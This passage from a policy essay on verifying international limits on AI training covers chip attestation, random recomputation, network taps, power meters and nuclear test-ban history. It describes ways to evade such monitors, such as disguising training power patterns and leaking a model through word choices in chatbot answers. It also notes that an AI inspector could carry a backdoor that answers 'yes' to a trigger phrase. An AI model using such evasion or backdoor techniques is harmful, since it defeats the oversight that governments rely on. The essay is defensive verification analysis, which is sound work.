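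Arms-control treaties offer some encouraging precedents. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) notes that under the Chemical Weapons Convention, inspectors can begin a challenge inspection within 12 hours of giving notice, and the host cannot refuse. START I, the 1991 treaty on American and Soviet nuclear arsenals, let inspectors stay around the clock at certain missile sites. The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, has no inspections and relies largely on what states choose to report. The Soviet Union, a party to the convention, ran a secret biological weapons programme until defectors exposed it. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) accordingly treats self-reporting by AI developers as no substitute for outside checks.

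Inspections also reveal more than any other method. A visitor sees the security arrangements and how the owners cool and connect the chips, and learns the names of the people who run them. Concern about proprietary information led the United States to reject a verification scheme for biological weapons, as Wasil and colleagues describe, and AI laboratories have at least as much to protect.

### Proof: reports signed by chips

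Attestation replaces the operator's word with a report signed by the chip. The manufacturer puts a secret key in each chip. When the chip starts up, it measures the software it loads and signs the result with the key. Anyone with the matching public key can confirm that the report is genuine and unaltered. To check the example claim, the chips would run agreed software that counts their operations and records which other chips took part in the same run. The verifier would then add up the counts for each run.

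Baker and colleagues think this approach could eventually leave the smallest margin of error, since it measures the calculation at the chip itself. It can also keep models and data secret, because the report needs to contain only totals. But Daley warns that a long series of totals could show how often a laboratory runs experiments, and that gaps caused by failures could show how reliable a country's computing is.

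An American company designed the H100, so Beijing has little reason to believe a report signed with a key from that company, and Washington would have the same doubts about a Chinese chip. Taking the chip apart might not reveal tampering. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft from 2026, cites researchers who hid a flaw in a chip by changing only the traces of other elements in its silicon. The change left the layout intact and almost nothing for an electron microscope to detect. According to the draft, arms control researchers have tried for three decades to build electronics that both sides of a nuclear treaty could trust, and have succeeded only with extremely simple devices.

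Commercial chips already have part of what attestation needs. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative notes that Nvidia's Hopper and Blackwell chips offer confidential computing, which protects data while a chip works on it. It considers this adequate for low-sensitivity work at a limited scale. Cloud customers can use attestation now to confirm that the right software is running, but rival governments cannot yet rely on it to confirm the same about each other's most valuable models.

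### Proof: recomputing a random sample

If the verifier cannot trust the operator's chips, it can repeat some of their work and see whether the answers match. The working draft sets out a way to do this without showing the work to anyone outside:

1. Devices on the data centre's network cables turn the passing traffic into hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data. Any change to the data changes the hash, and nobody can work backwards from the hash to the data.
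2. The verifier receives the hashes as they are made. The operator keeps the data.
3. Later, the verifier picks some hashes at random, and the operator has to bring the matching data to a sealed room inside its own facility.
4. Computers belonging to each side rerun the work there and compare the result with the record.
5. If both sides' computers agree, the verdict leaves the room and everything else stays.

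The fast chips that rerun the calculation don't have to be trustworthy. They receive the inputs but not the operator's declared answer, so a rigged chip would have no answer to copy. A small, simple computer that each side builds for itself then compares the rerun result with the declared one. Alternatively, the operator could use cryptography to prove that a calculation was correct without revealing its data. Lawfare describes this in general terms as one party running agreed code on private data while the other confirms the result and sees nothing else. The working draft keeps purely mathematical proofs in reserve until the methods mature.

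Random sampling makes the scheme affordable. Suppose a fraction f of the logged work segments is illicit and the verifier checks n of them. Each check misses with probability 1 − f, and the cheat escapes only if every check misses, so the chance of detection is

$$P = 1 - (1 - f)^n$$

With f = 1% and n = 300, P is about 95%. The table gives the chance of detection for other values.

| Illicit share of segments | 100 checks | 300 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
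|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 63% | 95% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1% | 10% | 26% | 63% | 95% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 3% | 10% | 26% |

The total number of segments does not enter the formula, provided it is much larger than n. But a forbidden run takes up a smaller share of a larger data centre's work, so finding it there takes more checks. In the example, one run at the limit is about 0.08% of what 100,000 chips do in a year. Three hundred checks would have a 21% chance of finding it, and a 95% chance would require about 3,800. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) works through a similar case, in which 3,200 checks catch 0.1% misreporting with 96% confidence. If a segment is one hour of one chip's work, rerunning 3,800 of them would keep 40 chips busy for about four days, though rerunning part of a large model requires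 enough chips to hold the whole model.

Whether a 21% chance of discovery is enough depends on how much more a party would gain by cheating than by cooperating. With Drexler's payoffs for cooperation and domination, a 5% chance removes the incentive to cheat, so 300 checks are more than enough. If mutual cooperation is worth 60 instead of 95, the required chance rises to 40%, and the verifier needs about 650 checks.

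The formula assumes that an illicit segment always fails its check. If disguise gets half of them through, 300 checks catch a 1% violation 78% of the time instead of 95%. The formula also assumes that the operator can't guess which segments the verifier will pick, so the hashes have to leave the building before the verifier chooses.

The formula's most important assumption is that the log is complete. If an operator leaves the forbidden run out, f falls to zero, and the verifier could recompute every segment in the log without finding anything. Recomputation can confirm that the log's contents are true, but the verifier needs another method to check that nothing is missing.

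Checks can also raise false alarms. Chips round their results, and the rounding depends on the order in which they add numbers, so an honest rerun can differ slightly from the original. If one honest segment in a thousand fails for reasons like this, 300 checks will produce at least one false alarm 26% of the time, and 3,800 checks will produce one 98% of the time. If governments treated every mismatch as a violation, the agreement would soon collapse, but if they dismissed every mismatch, a cheat could blame real violations on error. The working draft calls for the parties to agree in advance on how an investigation proceeds and how it ends. Better software can reduce false alarms. Cankaya and colleagues point to DeepSeek, which has published programs that give identical results every time, apparently with little loss of speed.

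Engineers have begun to build parts of this. Amodo is making a pilot system that recomputes work on a rack of Nvidia H200s. The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the checks and publishes its findings, including failures. The working draft sets a cost target of less than 10% of the price of the hardware being monitored, and ideally less than 1%. Nobody has yet shown that a full system can meet that target.

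### Infrastructure: network taps

Cankaya and colleagues have designed a gateway to supply the complete record that sampling needs. All traffic between the data centre and the outside world passes through the gateway, which hashes the contents and sends the hashes to the verifier. Because the operator worries that a device on its network might also send out secrets, a fused-glass splitter divides the light in the outgoing fibre and gives the operator an identical copy of everything the verifier receives. Both sides can inspect the splitter because it has no electronics.

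The gateway also has to stop the operator from smuggling out the results of secret work. The operator could hide a message in the spare fields of data packets or in the length of the gaps between them. To prevent this, the gateway overwrites the fields with random numbers that both sides help to generate, and releases packets on a fixed schedule.

A cheat could still smuggle out data by hiding it in a chatbot's answers, choosing among words to which the model assigns similar probabilities. Cankaya and colleagues estimate that this could leak about 0.1 bits per token (a word or part of one), even when the verifier recomputes the answers. A data centre with 200,000 chips at full output could leak about 40 megabits a second this way, enough to smuggle out a one-terabyte model in less than three days. The researchers regard this as the worst case and think that more repeatable calculations could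 bring the rate close to zero.

The gateway makes the finished model hard to take out of the building, but it does not directly prevent the forbidden training run in the example. That obstacle matters less to a cheat willing to use the model on site. Monitoring the training itself requires taps on the much faster cables between the chips, and those taps are harder to build.

Cankaya and colleagues expect a demonstration gateway to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. No one has tested a hardware version yet. Their software simulation handled about 39 megabits a second, while a single link at the edge of a data centre typically carries 100 gigabits a second. However, researchers at Rice University have built a similar device for cleaning traffic that works at that higher speed.

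### Infrastructure: power meters

A secret training run uses electricity even if it sends no data out. When thousands of chips train a model together, they alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, so the building's power use rises and falls in a regular cycle. Chips that answer users' questions draw power much less regularly. In *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026) adapted a method from sonar and the search for gravitational waves to track this cycle even when it speeds up or slows down.

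They tested it on simulated data. When the operator made no attempt to hide, the method detected at least 96% of training runs in five minutes of readings, with a false alarm in 1% of the periods without training. The meter has to take only two readings a second. (A 1% rate would still mean about three false alarms a day, so longer observation needs a stricter threshold.)

Kimpson and colleagues then tried eight ways of hiding the beat. Only one worked, which was to vary the amount of work in each step extremely widely. This concealed training in up to 73% of five-minute periods, but over a full day the detection method still caught at least 87% of these runs, with a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per run. In small-scale tests, the disguise also meant that the operator needed 93% to 267% more computing to get an equally good model. The example data centre could complete an undisguised run at the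 limit in seven hours, while a disguised run of the same quality would take 13 to 26 hours, giving the meter more time to detect it.

The meter detects a rhythm but doesn't measure the size of a run. To check the example claim, the verifier would multiply the rhythm's duration by the number of chips to get an upper bound on the run's size, then ask the operator to account for it. Other work with a similar rhythm also sets off the alarm. A large enough battery between the chips and the meter would flatten the signal completely, which Kimpson and colleagues did not model. They also considered only training in which all the chips work in step. The method's error rates are predictions, because nobody has yet tested it on a real data centre.

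Measurements on real hardware exist for single chips. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, clamped a current probe around the power cables of one H200 and recorded it ten million times a second. Using five seconds of data, a classifier distinguished training, question-answering and non-AI work with 97% accuracy, including for models it had not been trained on. They also tested four ways of disguising training, which slowed it by 28% to 69%. A classifier tested on each disguise after training on the others detected three of the four at least 99% of the time. The fourth mixed brief updates to a small part of the model with long stretches of ordinary question-answering, and the classifier detected it 48% to 88% of the time. Adding a rule to detect the brief dip in power during each update raised this to at least 98%.

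Chips also measure their own power use, and reading those figures would be easier than installing probes. But the operator controls the software that reads them, and could replay figures from a permitted job. An external probe avoids this problem but requires access to every monitored chip.

A determined cheater would keep adjusting its workload until the classifier passed it. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) identifies this weakness in any check based on general patterns. Researchers devised the published disguises in a few months, but a state could spend years on the problem, using its own copy of the equipment.

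Probes near the chip could also reveal secrets beyond what verification needs. Gargiulo and Kulp note that other researchers have used physical signals of this kind to recover the structure and weights of neural networks. A slow meter on the building's main cable would reveal much less, but it would still show the rival how heavily the data centre is working, and probably when large training runs start and stop.

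### An AI inspector that answers yes or no

A simple program could apply the limit if every run in the log were accurately labelled, but harder cases require judgement. For example, forty runs, each below 10²⁴ operations, might be one large run that somebody split up. Finding out requires reading code, schedules and engineers' notes, which a laboratory would not show to a foreign inspector.

An AI model could read the records instead. The two governments would agree on the model, its instructions and the question. The operator would bring its records to a sealed facility, where each side would run the model on computers it trusts. If the two answers matched, a single "yes" or "no" would leave the facility. Both sides would then erase the machines. The working draft includes such inspector agents in its sealed room. *Verification for International AI Governance*, a 2025 Oxford report by Harack,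 Trager and colleagues, proposes a data centre that both sides have verified, where they can run such private calculations.

A single yes-or-no answer reveals very little, but the answers to twenty well-chosen questions can distinguish a million possibilities, so a treaty would have to fix the questions beforehand and limit their number. The verifier could also learn a little more by making its computer fail on purpose, since a missing answer carries some information. The working draft would limit how many such faults can occur before an investigation begins.

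The AI inspector is the weakest part of the system. Both governments would have copies, so the operator could privately rewrite its records until the inspector passed them. Whoever trained the model could also have trained it to output "yes" whenever it was given a certain phrase, and neither side could rule this out by examining the model's weights. Daley cites research that measured and reduced the information leaking from six narrow verification tasks, but nobody has shown that a whole system of this kind would withstand a hostile state.

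Harack and colleagues nonetheless conclude that rules on data-centre computing, which states cannot verify today, could become verifiable after about five years of serious effort. They conclude this even though they assume that developers will be able to train large models across many small sites, that algorithms will improve quickly, and that armies and intelligence agencies will use AI for secret work that a treaty has to cover. They expect much less progress on verifying rules for AI in weapons, because a drone or missile is mobile and its owner will not let a rival examine it.

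This is hard to reconcile with Vaynman and Volpe's conclusion that controls on AI will fail. They differ partly because Vaynman and Volpe are mostly concerned with military uses, on which the two assessments nearly agree. The rest of the disagreement is about whether engineers can build equipment that gives inspectors evidence without exposing secrets. Vaynman and Volpe reason from past cases, in which inspectors saw whatever was in front of them. Harack and colleagues are counting on equipment that did not exist in those cases and mostly does not exist yet.

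### Verification as a cover for espionage

Governments have often suspected that inspections are a cover for spying, and they have sometimes been right to worry. In early 1963, the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev offered three on-site inspections a year to verify a ban on nuclear tests, and Washington asked for seven. Inspectors were needed because instruments could not always tell an underground explosion from an earthquake, but each visit was also a chance to look around. The treaty the two governments signed later that year left out underground tests, as Daley recounts.

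The objection is strong against visits and probes on individual chips. It is weaker against the hashing schemes, because the secret data stays in the operator's facility and the operator can examine everything that leaves. Iraq and the Soviet Union had no comparable safeguard, since no country can check what an inspector remembers. Daley calls this property filterability and wants it in every cooperative channel, so that the inspected state can confirm what the other side collected, kept and passed on. Harack and colleagues also advise keeping AI infrastructure away from sensitive sites where possible, so that a leak would do less harm.

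Daley thinks the problem remains despite this. The monitoring state can combine the harmless-looking figures with satellite images, hiring records and its own intelligence, and can store the figures until better AI can extract more from them. Fearing this, the inspected state offers less data. That leaves more doubt about compliance, which domestic opponents of the agreement use to demand closer inspection, reviving the original fear. He therefore thinks a better monitor can make agreement harder.

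The loss from verification is only what the rival learns beyond what it could find out anyway. A country's satellites can already find large data centres and estimate their power supply, and its spies presumably target the laboratories with or without a treaty. The added loss from a slow power meter and a stream of hashes is probably small at a commercial data centre and larger at one that does military work. Governments may well exempt military sites for this reason, and a forbidden run could then take place in one of them.

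### Data centres that nobody has declared

All of these methods depend on knowing which buildings to monitor. An unregistered chip doesn't report to anyone, an unknown cable has no tap, and random sampling cannot reach work that isn't logged. Cankaya and colleagues exclude undeclared computing from their design. Better monitoring equipment at declared sites may also increase the temptation to build secret ones.

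To find hidden sites, Scher and colleagues would combine older methods: records of chip sales, mandatory reporting, intelligence, data on electricity use, challenge inspections and whistleblowers. Few factories can make advanced chips, so a state could track new chips from the day they leave the factory. Chips sold before tracking began and chips that a rival makes at home are harder to find. Past discoveries have depended partly on luck. Wasil and colleagues note that an Iranian opposition group exposed Iran's secret nuclear work in 2002, and that inspectors later confirmed the violations.

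The lower the limit on a training run, the harder it is to find violations. A thousand H100s could complete a run of 10²⁴ operations in a month while drawing about 1.5 megawatts, which an ordinary industrial building could supply. Baker and colleagues aim their methods at runs that use thousands of chips for several months, so these methods could miss a single run at this limit. At a limit of 10²⁶, a cheat would need 100,000 H100s for a month and about 150 megawatts. A site of that size is very hard to hide, but the higher limit would also permit far more powerful models. If developers learn to train efficiently across many sites at once, as Harack and colleagues assume, a cheat could divide even that run among a hundred small buildings.

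## Joint verification research before any treaty

Developing verification tools with a rival commits a state to much less than using them. To test whether a power meter can catch a hidden training run, a government needs a room of computers and someone who will try to cheat. It doesn't have to find its rival's secret data centres first. Neither government accepts a limit on its AI, so neither falls behind if the other breaks its word. The test can run a publicly available model on ordinary chips bought for the purpose, so visitors see nothing of a working laboratory. Each side also learns what the other would accept as evidence, which it could not learn by doing the research alone.

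*Nuclear Arms Control Verification* (2023) argues that the foreseeable problems of verifying AI limits would be no worse than those nuclear inspectors have managed, provided that governments prepare. They need private, secure and affordable ways to check chips, and an initial monitoring system whose gaps they can close quickly once leaders want to. Engineers can do most of the work on chip checks using test equipment. The monitoring system has to be installed in real data centres, which exposes a state to the risks of using the tools as well as developing them.

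Harack and colleagues expect early research to make later agreements cheaper and less of a security concern. Whether it also makes them more likely is a political question, and the best evidence comes from nuclear testing, where governments argued for almost forty years about how to detect underground explosions.

### Test bans from 1958 to 1990

An underground nuclear test shakes the ground much as an earthquake does, so the argument was largely about seismology. According to *The GSE Story* (Console, 2025), the British delegation at a conference in Geneva in July 1958 proposed a network of 160 to 170 stations on land, each with about ten sensors. Governments never built it. In 1963 President Kennedy still hoped for a complete ban, but he and Khrushchev could not agree on the number of inspections. Daley points out that each side's number was a political judgement about how much doubt to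 accept, and that neither came from a seismologist. The treaty their governments signed that August banned tests in the atmosphere, under water and in space, but not underground.

By the late 1960s seismologists could monitor underground tests about as well as Washington had wanted in 1963, even without the network, but the two governments did not go back and finish the treaty. In this case, interest in a complete ban came before the means to verify it, and better seismology did not revive that interest.

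The next treaty, the Threshold Test Ban Treaty, went wrong in a more instructive way. President Nixon and the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev signed it on 3 July 1974. It limited underground tests to 150 kilotons, about ten times the yield of the Hiroshima bomb. Edward Ifft, who was deputy to the chief American negotiator, writes in *The Threshold Test Ban Treaty* that scientists from both sides went up to the blackboard during formal meetings, and that the two sides completed the treaty in five weeks.

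Everyone involved knew that distant seismic stations measured a test only roughly. As van der Vink and Paine (1993), in *The Politics of Verification*, explain, a test of exactly 150 kilotons would register between 75 and 300 kilotons 95% of the time, an uncertainty factor of two. Combining independent measurements narrows the range. If each of Z methods has an uncertainty factor of K, the combined factor is

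$$F = K^{1/\sqrt{Z}}$$

so two methods with a factor of 2 give about 1.6, and three give 1.5.

Geology caused a further error that combining methods could not remove. Hot rock under Nevada weakens seismic waves, so a formula fitted to Nevada tests overestimates the yield of explosions in most other places. In 1965 it put an 80-kiloton American test in Alaska at 300 kilotons. To address this, the negotiators agreed that each side would hand over the yields and geology of some past tests, but only after ratification. Several American senators then held back from ratifying because they doubted the measurements. The two sides did not exchange the data that would have reduced those doubts until June 1988, more than twelve years after both began observing the limit. Through the 1980s the US government repeatedly accused Moscow of "likely" violations, using a correction for geology that was about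 half what the seismic data suggested.

This is probably the best historical argument for doing the research before a treaty. The technical cooperation depended on ratification, and ratification depended on confidence in the measurements, so each delayed the other for over a decade.

Political leaders eventually ended the deadlock. In 1986 President Reagan, under pressure from Mikhail Gorbachev for a complete ban, offered to negotiate step by step towards an end to testing if the two sides first worked out how to verify the 1974 treaty. Weapons scientists from both countries met in Geneva in 1987. The following May their governments agreed to measure one test at each other's sites, according to the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Joint Verification Experiment*. The American method used an electrical cable in a hole about ten metres from the bomb. The shock wave crushed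 the cable as it spread, and how fast the cable shortened indicated the size of the explosion. Soviet scientists attended a test in Nevada on 17 August 1988, and Americans measured one at Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan on 14 September.

The cable measurement put the Nevada test at 155 to 163 kilotons, which was over the limit, but it was accurate only to within about 30%, so it did not prove a violation. Distant Soviet seismic stations put the same test at 140 kilotons. Sykes and Ekstrom (1989), in *Comparison of Seismic and Hydrodynamic Yield Determinations*, estimated the Kazakhstan test at 113 kilotons from seismic waves. Distant seismology, which Washington had called inadequate, seems to have done about as well as the cable method Washington preferred.

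Both sides were nevertheless satisfied. They allowed the cable for tests above 50 kilotons, added seismic stations inside each country, and brought the treaty into force on 11 December 1990. Soviet teams monitored two American tests before the United States stopped testing in 1992. The Americans never monitored a Soviet test under the new rules, because Gorbachev had already stopped Soviet testing. Viktor Mikhailov, who led the Soviet technical team in Nevada, thought the main result was the chance to get to know the American physicists. The leaders already wanted an agreement, and the experiment gave them enough confidence to ratify one.

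### Two programmes that ran ahead of politics

Sweden proposed the Group of Scientific Experts when talks on a complete ban were stuck, and the disarmament conference in Geneva set it up on 22 July 1976 (Conference on Disarmament, 1991). Scientists from more than 50 countries took part over the next twenty years, meeting once or twice a year and working by consensus. They designed a worldwide system for sharing seismic data and tested it globally in 1984, in 1991 and from 1995. *GSETT 3* (1994), written while they were planning the third test, describes it as an operationally realistic trial of the whole system.

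The meetings continued through the worst Cold War tensions of the early 1980s, probably because they committed nobody to anything. When negotiations on a complete ban began in 1994, the diplomats already had a tested design. In January 1996, during the talks, *Monitoring a CTBT* (Ringdal, 1996) presented lessons from the third trial that could still affect the final system. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature that September.

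In this case, the verification technique preceded the treaty by almost two decades. It seems to have saved time once the governments wanted a treaty, but it can't be credited with producing one, since the end of the Cold War had changed what they wanted. Even so, the US Senate rejected the treaty in October 1999, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty*.

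Daley considers the group an imperfect model for AI because it took twenty years and could rely on existing arms control institutions. He suggests short testing cycles that engineers can revise as they go, beginning with parallel national or unofficial exercises.

The UK–Norway Initiative, which began in 2007, is the closest precedent for research with stand-ins. It studied how inspectors could confirm that a state had dismantled a nuclear warhead. Britain could not show Norwegians a real warhead without spreading knowledge of how to build one, which the Non-Proliferation Treaty forbids. So the two countries built a mock-up, replacing the bomb material with cobalt-60, a radioactive source they could safely reveal. For an exercise in Norway in 2009 they swapped roles, with Norwegians guarding the mock-up and British officials inspecting it. They also built an information barrier, a device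 that measures radiation from a closed container and shows only a pass or fail result.

The teams found that an inspector could follow an object through dismantlement without seeing its design. It was harder to decide how each side could trust the device after the other had been alone with it, and AI verifiers now face the same problem with chips. No treaty has used the methods in nearly two decades because political will has been lacking, and it may be a good deal longer before one does. In June 2024 Brazil and Norway were still consulting on a proposal for a United Nations expert group to continue such work, according to VCDNP's *A Group of Scientific and Technical Experts on Nuclear Disarmament Verification*.

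### Proposals for AI

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", an open letter asking the US government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. More than 1,300 people eventually signed. According to the letter, reproduced in Zvi's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the means to slow down together. The letter does not call for a pause, as The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* notes. The signatories want governments to have the option, which is also Drexler's reason for starting early.

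The letter leaves open who should build the tools. The Institute for Progress proposes an AI Verification Consortium, led by CAISI together with industry and partly funded by philanthropy. The consortium would decide what governments and companies need to verify and by when, pay technical teams, and eventually build a data centre to demonstrate a complete system. It would also lend out hardware, which matters in a field of about 50 people because one advanced AI server can cost hundreds of thousands of dollars, a full rack more than $3 million, and an ideal cluster for prototypes tens of millions.

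The plan includes a contest in which each team would run real AI work on a cluster drawing less than a megawatt, enough for several hundred older chips. The teams would make mock agreements with each other, for instance to answer users' questions but not to train models. The organisers would pay prizes to teams that cheated without getting caught and to teams that proved another team had cheated. The Institute for Progress accepts that no contest could match what a state's intelligence services would try, but considers one much better than developing verification tools that nobody tries to defeat.

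The consortium would be American. Other countries' AI institutes could enter the contest, and Washington would use its dialogue with Beijing to discuss which tools each side might use, but each country would develop its own. In a note, the Institute for Progress concedes that American involvement may lower other governments' confidence in the results. It would ideally have several governments take part or at least watch, but thinks speed matters more. That may be the right choice for the United States, but it gives up the main benefit of joint research, a tool that Beijing would trust too.

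The Carnegie Endowment (2026) also prefers parallel work, because it thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. Dong Ting, a researcher at Tsinghua, wants something closer to a shared project. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, Dong calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to work out together how independent checks could avoid exposing model weights or trade secrets.

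### Conditions for research that both sides can trust

Shih and colleagues treat "mutually trusted R&D" as a subject in its own right. A tool can work perfectly and still be useless if one government suspects the people who tested it. Current proposals and the nuclear record together suggest five conditions:

- Both sides choose the instruments. The United States had settled on the cable before the 1988 experiment, which left people free to suspect that it had other reasons for the choice.
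- They agree beforehand what the attackers can do and how much error is acceptable. Daley adds that the funding should be public and that other teams should be able to repeat the tests.
- The attackers have real independence. At Lucid Computing's test site, the team that attacks the checks also has technical authority over the test plan, according to Amodo.
- Everything secret stays out of the room, or goes to a small panel that both governments accept. Daley would let such a panel protect its methods but publish its conclusions and margins of error.
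- The parties settle what they will publish before they know the results. After 1988 the US government refused to release the yield of the Soviet test, even though Moscow had given permission, and researchers went to court over it.

Amodo mentions no Chinese partner in describing its own pilot or Lucid's site. Lucid and others are also developing the contest idea. Joint work by Americans and Chinese is at an earlier stage and is mostly discussion. For example, China Focus' *AI Governance Research as the Proving Ground for U.S.–China Cooperation* reports that researchers from the US-based Safe AI Forum met scholars at Fudan University on 10 March 2026 to compare how the two countries regulate frontier AI.

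### A minimal US–Chinese experiment

A first joint test could use one site in each country, as the US-Soviet Joint Verification Experiment did in 1988, and could be small enough for two universities to run.

1. **Chips.** Each side buys one server with eight Nvidia H200s for its own site. Washington has approved sales of this chip to China, so nothing has to cross the border specially. If the Chinese team is willing, it adds a server with Chinese chips, which a real agreement would also have to cover.
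2. **Workload.** The host declares that the server will only answer questions, using a public model. It then runs 100 one-hour sessions in random order. Fifty are honest, and in the other fifty the host secretly trains a model and disguises this however it likes.
3. **Measurement.** The visitors bring several identical power probes and devices for hashing network traffic. The host picks some at random to take apart and installs the others. The visitors later choose pieces of logged work at random, and both teams rerun them.
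4. **Results.** The visitors write down a verdict on each session before the host reveals the order. Both teams keep all the data and publish the score, then swap roles at the other site.

Suppose the visitors catch 45 of the 50 dishonest sessions and raise no false alarms. The true detection rate then probably lies between 79% and 96%, and the false-alarm rate could still be as high as 6%. A trial of this size could show whether a tool deserves more work, but not whether a treaty could depend on it. The teams would need about 3,000 honest sessions without a false alarm to be confident that the false-alarm rate is below one in a thousand.

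Eight chips also cannot reproduce how power use rises and falls in a large building, or the traffic between thousands of processors. But the 200 sessions take only about eight days of computing in total, and the two Nvidia servers would probably cost less than a million dollars. The two teams would also have to answer practical questions that don't come up in a national project, such as who keeps the spare probes overnight.

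### What could go wrong

A rival that takes part in joint research will learn how the verification tools fail. This matters more for power classifiers, which a cheat can learn to fool, than for random recomputation, which can still work when the cheat knows the method. But either country can already buy an H200 and a probe and practise alone, so joint research gives away only what one side would otherwise have kept secret, such as a detection method that its intelligence service relies on. This loss should be small if both teams bring only methods they would be willing to publish. In return, both states can find weaknesses before signing a treaty, which they would much prefer to finding them afterwards.

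Export controls have stopped this kind of work before. In 1979 the United States proposed putting an American seismic station at Obninsk, near Moscow, and the Soviet government accepted a few months later. By then Soviet troops were in Afghanistan and new American technology controls barred the equipment, so the United States withdrew the proposal, as van der Vink and Paine recount. Export controls could block the H200 too. The Institute for Progress considers the approved sales to China a gap in chip controls and wants it closed. If that happened, the experiment could use chips already in China, or weaker ones, because the logic of random sampling doesn't depend on chip speed. The American team would still need legal advice, since US export rules cover technical know-how as well as goods.

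Private groups sometimes got further than governments. In May 1986 the Natural Resources Defense Council, an American environmental organisation, agreed with the Soviet Academy of Sciences to install three temporary seismic stations around the test site in Kazakhstan. The following year members of Congress proposed twelve official stations to continue the work. The White House rejected the proposal while complaining that seismologists had no hard data from Soviet territory.

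The White House's refusal is a reason to worry that a government might join research in bad faith to delay limits, even if it doesn't sabotage the work. The cable method works only at a test that the host has announced, so it cannot catch secret tests under a complete ban. In 1988 Frank Gaffney, who had just left a senior post at the Pentagon, wrote that some officials liked this limitation because time spent on the cable postponed discussion of such a ban. Van der Vink and Paine conclude that the strategy worked. A government that wants no limits on AI could similarly join a long study of monitors for declared data centres and answer every proposed limit by saying that the study isn't finished. That delay would harm a rival that wants a limit soon, so joint research would fail the zero-regret test even if no secrets leaked.

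The research might also succeed and go unused. *All hands on deck to build the datacenter lie detector* reports no clear consensus on whether tools that were ready to deploy would change leaders' decisions. Verification addresses fear of the rival, which is the usual argument against slowing down, but governments may want faster AI more than protection from its risks. As Daley puts it, verification cannot create a shared interest in restraint where there is none. If the tools go unused, each country will have wasted some money and perhaps a year of several engineers' time. A fixed end date would limit that loss. It would also make stalling harder, because both governments would have to respond to a published result by a date they had chosen.

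## Shared safety standards and testing methods

Two governments can share a safety standard without sending inspectors or building a laboratory together. They agree on a text, and each applies it at home. How much this commits them to depends on what the text contains, because people who work on AI use the word "standard" for at least four things:

- A common vocabulary settles what words such as "incident" mean.
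- A test procedure sets out how to measure something, such as how well a model finds flaws in software.
- A risk threshold marks the result at which a model counts as too dangerous.
- A required safeguard is what the developer must then do, such as delaying release.

Each step on the list requires more commitment than the one before. Agreeing on vocabulary requires almost none, but it is useful. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, so Chinese and American officials can discuss "AI safety" while meaning different things. The Straits Times reports that the Trump administration now prefers the term "superintelligence" for AI. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) reserves that word for AI that can do any cognitive work at a level far beyond humans. A joint statement on the risks of superintelligence could therefore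 refer to today's chatbots or to something far more powerful.

A test procedure takes staff and computing time, and it may force a developer to learn something it would rather not know. A threshold constrains the developer more, even if crossing it has no formal consequences, because critics at home will ask why a model that crossed it is still on sale.

A required safeguard can shorten a country's lead. Suppose both governments agree that a developer must wait 60 days before releasing any model that crosses a biological threshold, while it adds protections. If American companies comply and Chinese companies do not, the 93-day public lead that Raschka measured would shrink to 33 days. This could happen without bad faith in Beijing if Chinese regulators were slower to enforce the rule.

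### How a shared test would work

Help with making a pathogen is a plausible danger to begin with, because an epidemic would not stay in the country where it started. Casper and Mindermann reported in July that several developers could no longer rule out a high risk of biological misuse from their models. Other developers were close to releasing similar models for anyone to download. A shared test could work like this:

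1. The two sides describe the danger narrowly enough to measure. "Biological risk" is too broad. "Lets a biology graduate do laboratory work that normally takes years of training" is closer.
2. They choose a procedure. In an uplift study, one group of volunteers uses the model and another has only ordinary tools such as a search engine. Both groups attempt the same harmless task, which needs similar skills to the dangerous one.
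3. They agree on a scoring rule, such as the difference between the two groups' success rates.
4. They agree on what to report. Casper and Mindermann want a report to include the version of the system, the setting, the task, the methods testers used to draw out the model's abilities, the criteria for success, and the assumptions that connect the result to a real risk.
5. Each side writes its own tasks, keeps them secret, and runs the test on its own models.

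The scoring rule has to account for statistical uncertainty. If 30 of 100 volunteers succeed with the model and 20 of 100 succeed without it, the uplift is 10 percentage points, but with groups this small the true figure could plausibly lie between −2 and 22. If the threshold is 15 points, this result doesn't settle whether the model passes. The two governments would have to decide in advance whether a developer must show that the uplift is below 15 or a regulator must show that it is above. Narrowing the range to 5 points either way would take about 570 volunteers in each group, which would be hard to arrange for every new model. Putting written questions to the model is much cheaper, but Casper and Mindermann note persistent gaps between AI systems' results on such benchmarks and their behavior in practice.

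Secret tasks also make the two countries' results difficult to compare. To help with this, both governments could first run their private tests on the same downloadable model. If it scores 40% on the American questions and 60% on the Chinese ones, the Chinese questions are probably easier, and each side can allow for that without seeing the other's questions. The two sides could also practise the whole procedure on a harmless subject. Bucknall and colleagues suggest testing for a model's tendency to produce false or biased content, and think international work would be particularly useful for tests in many languages.

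A model that scores low on a test for dangerous behaviour may still be unsafe, because it could behave worse than testers have seen. Some testers therefore first remove its tendency to refuse requests, give it extra tools, or slightly alter its weights. A developer that wants a reassuring result can put less effort into the test, so the agreed procedure needs to specify a minimum. Specifying one makes the exchange sensitive, because a technique that draws out a model's best performance in a test may also improve the product. Bucknall and colleagues give the example of telling a model to "think step by step". This raised scores on many tasks, and some developers later put it into the standing instructions of their reasoning models.

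### The texts that exist in 2026

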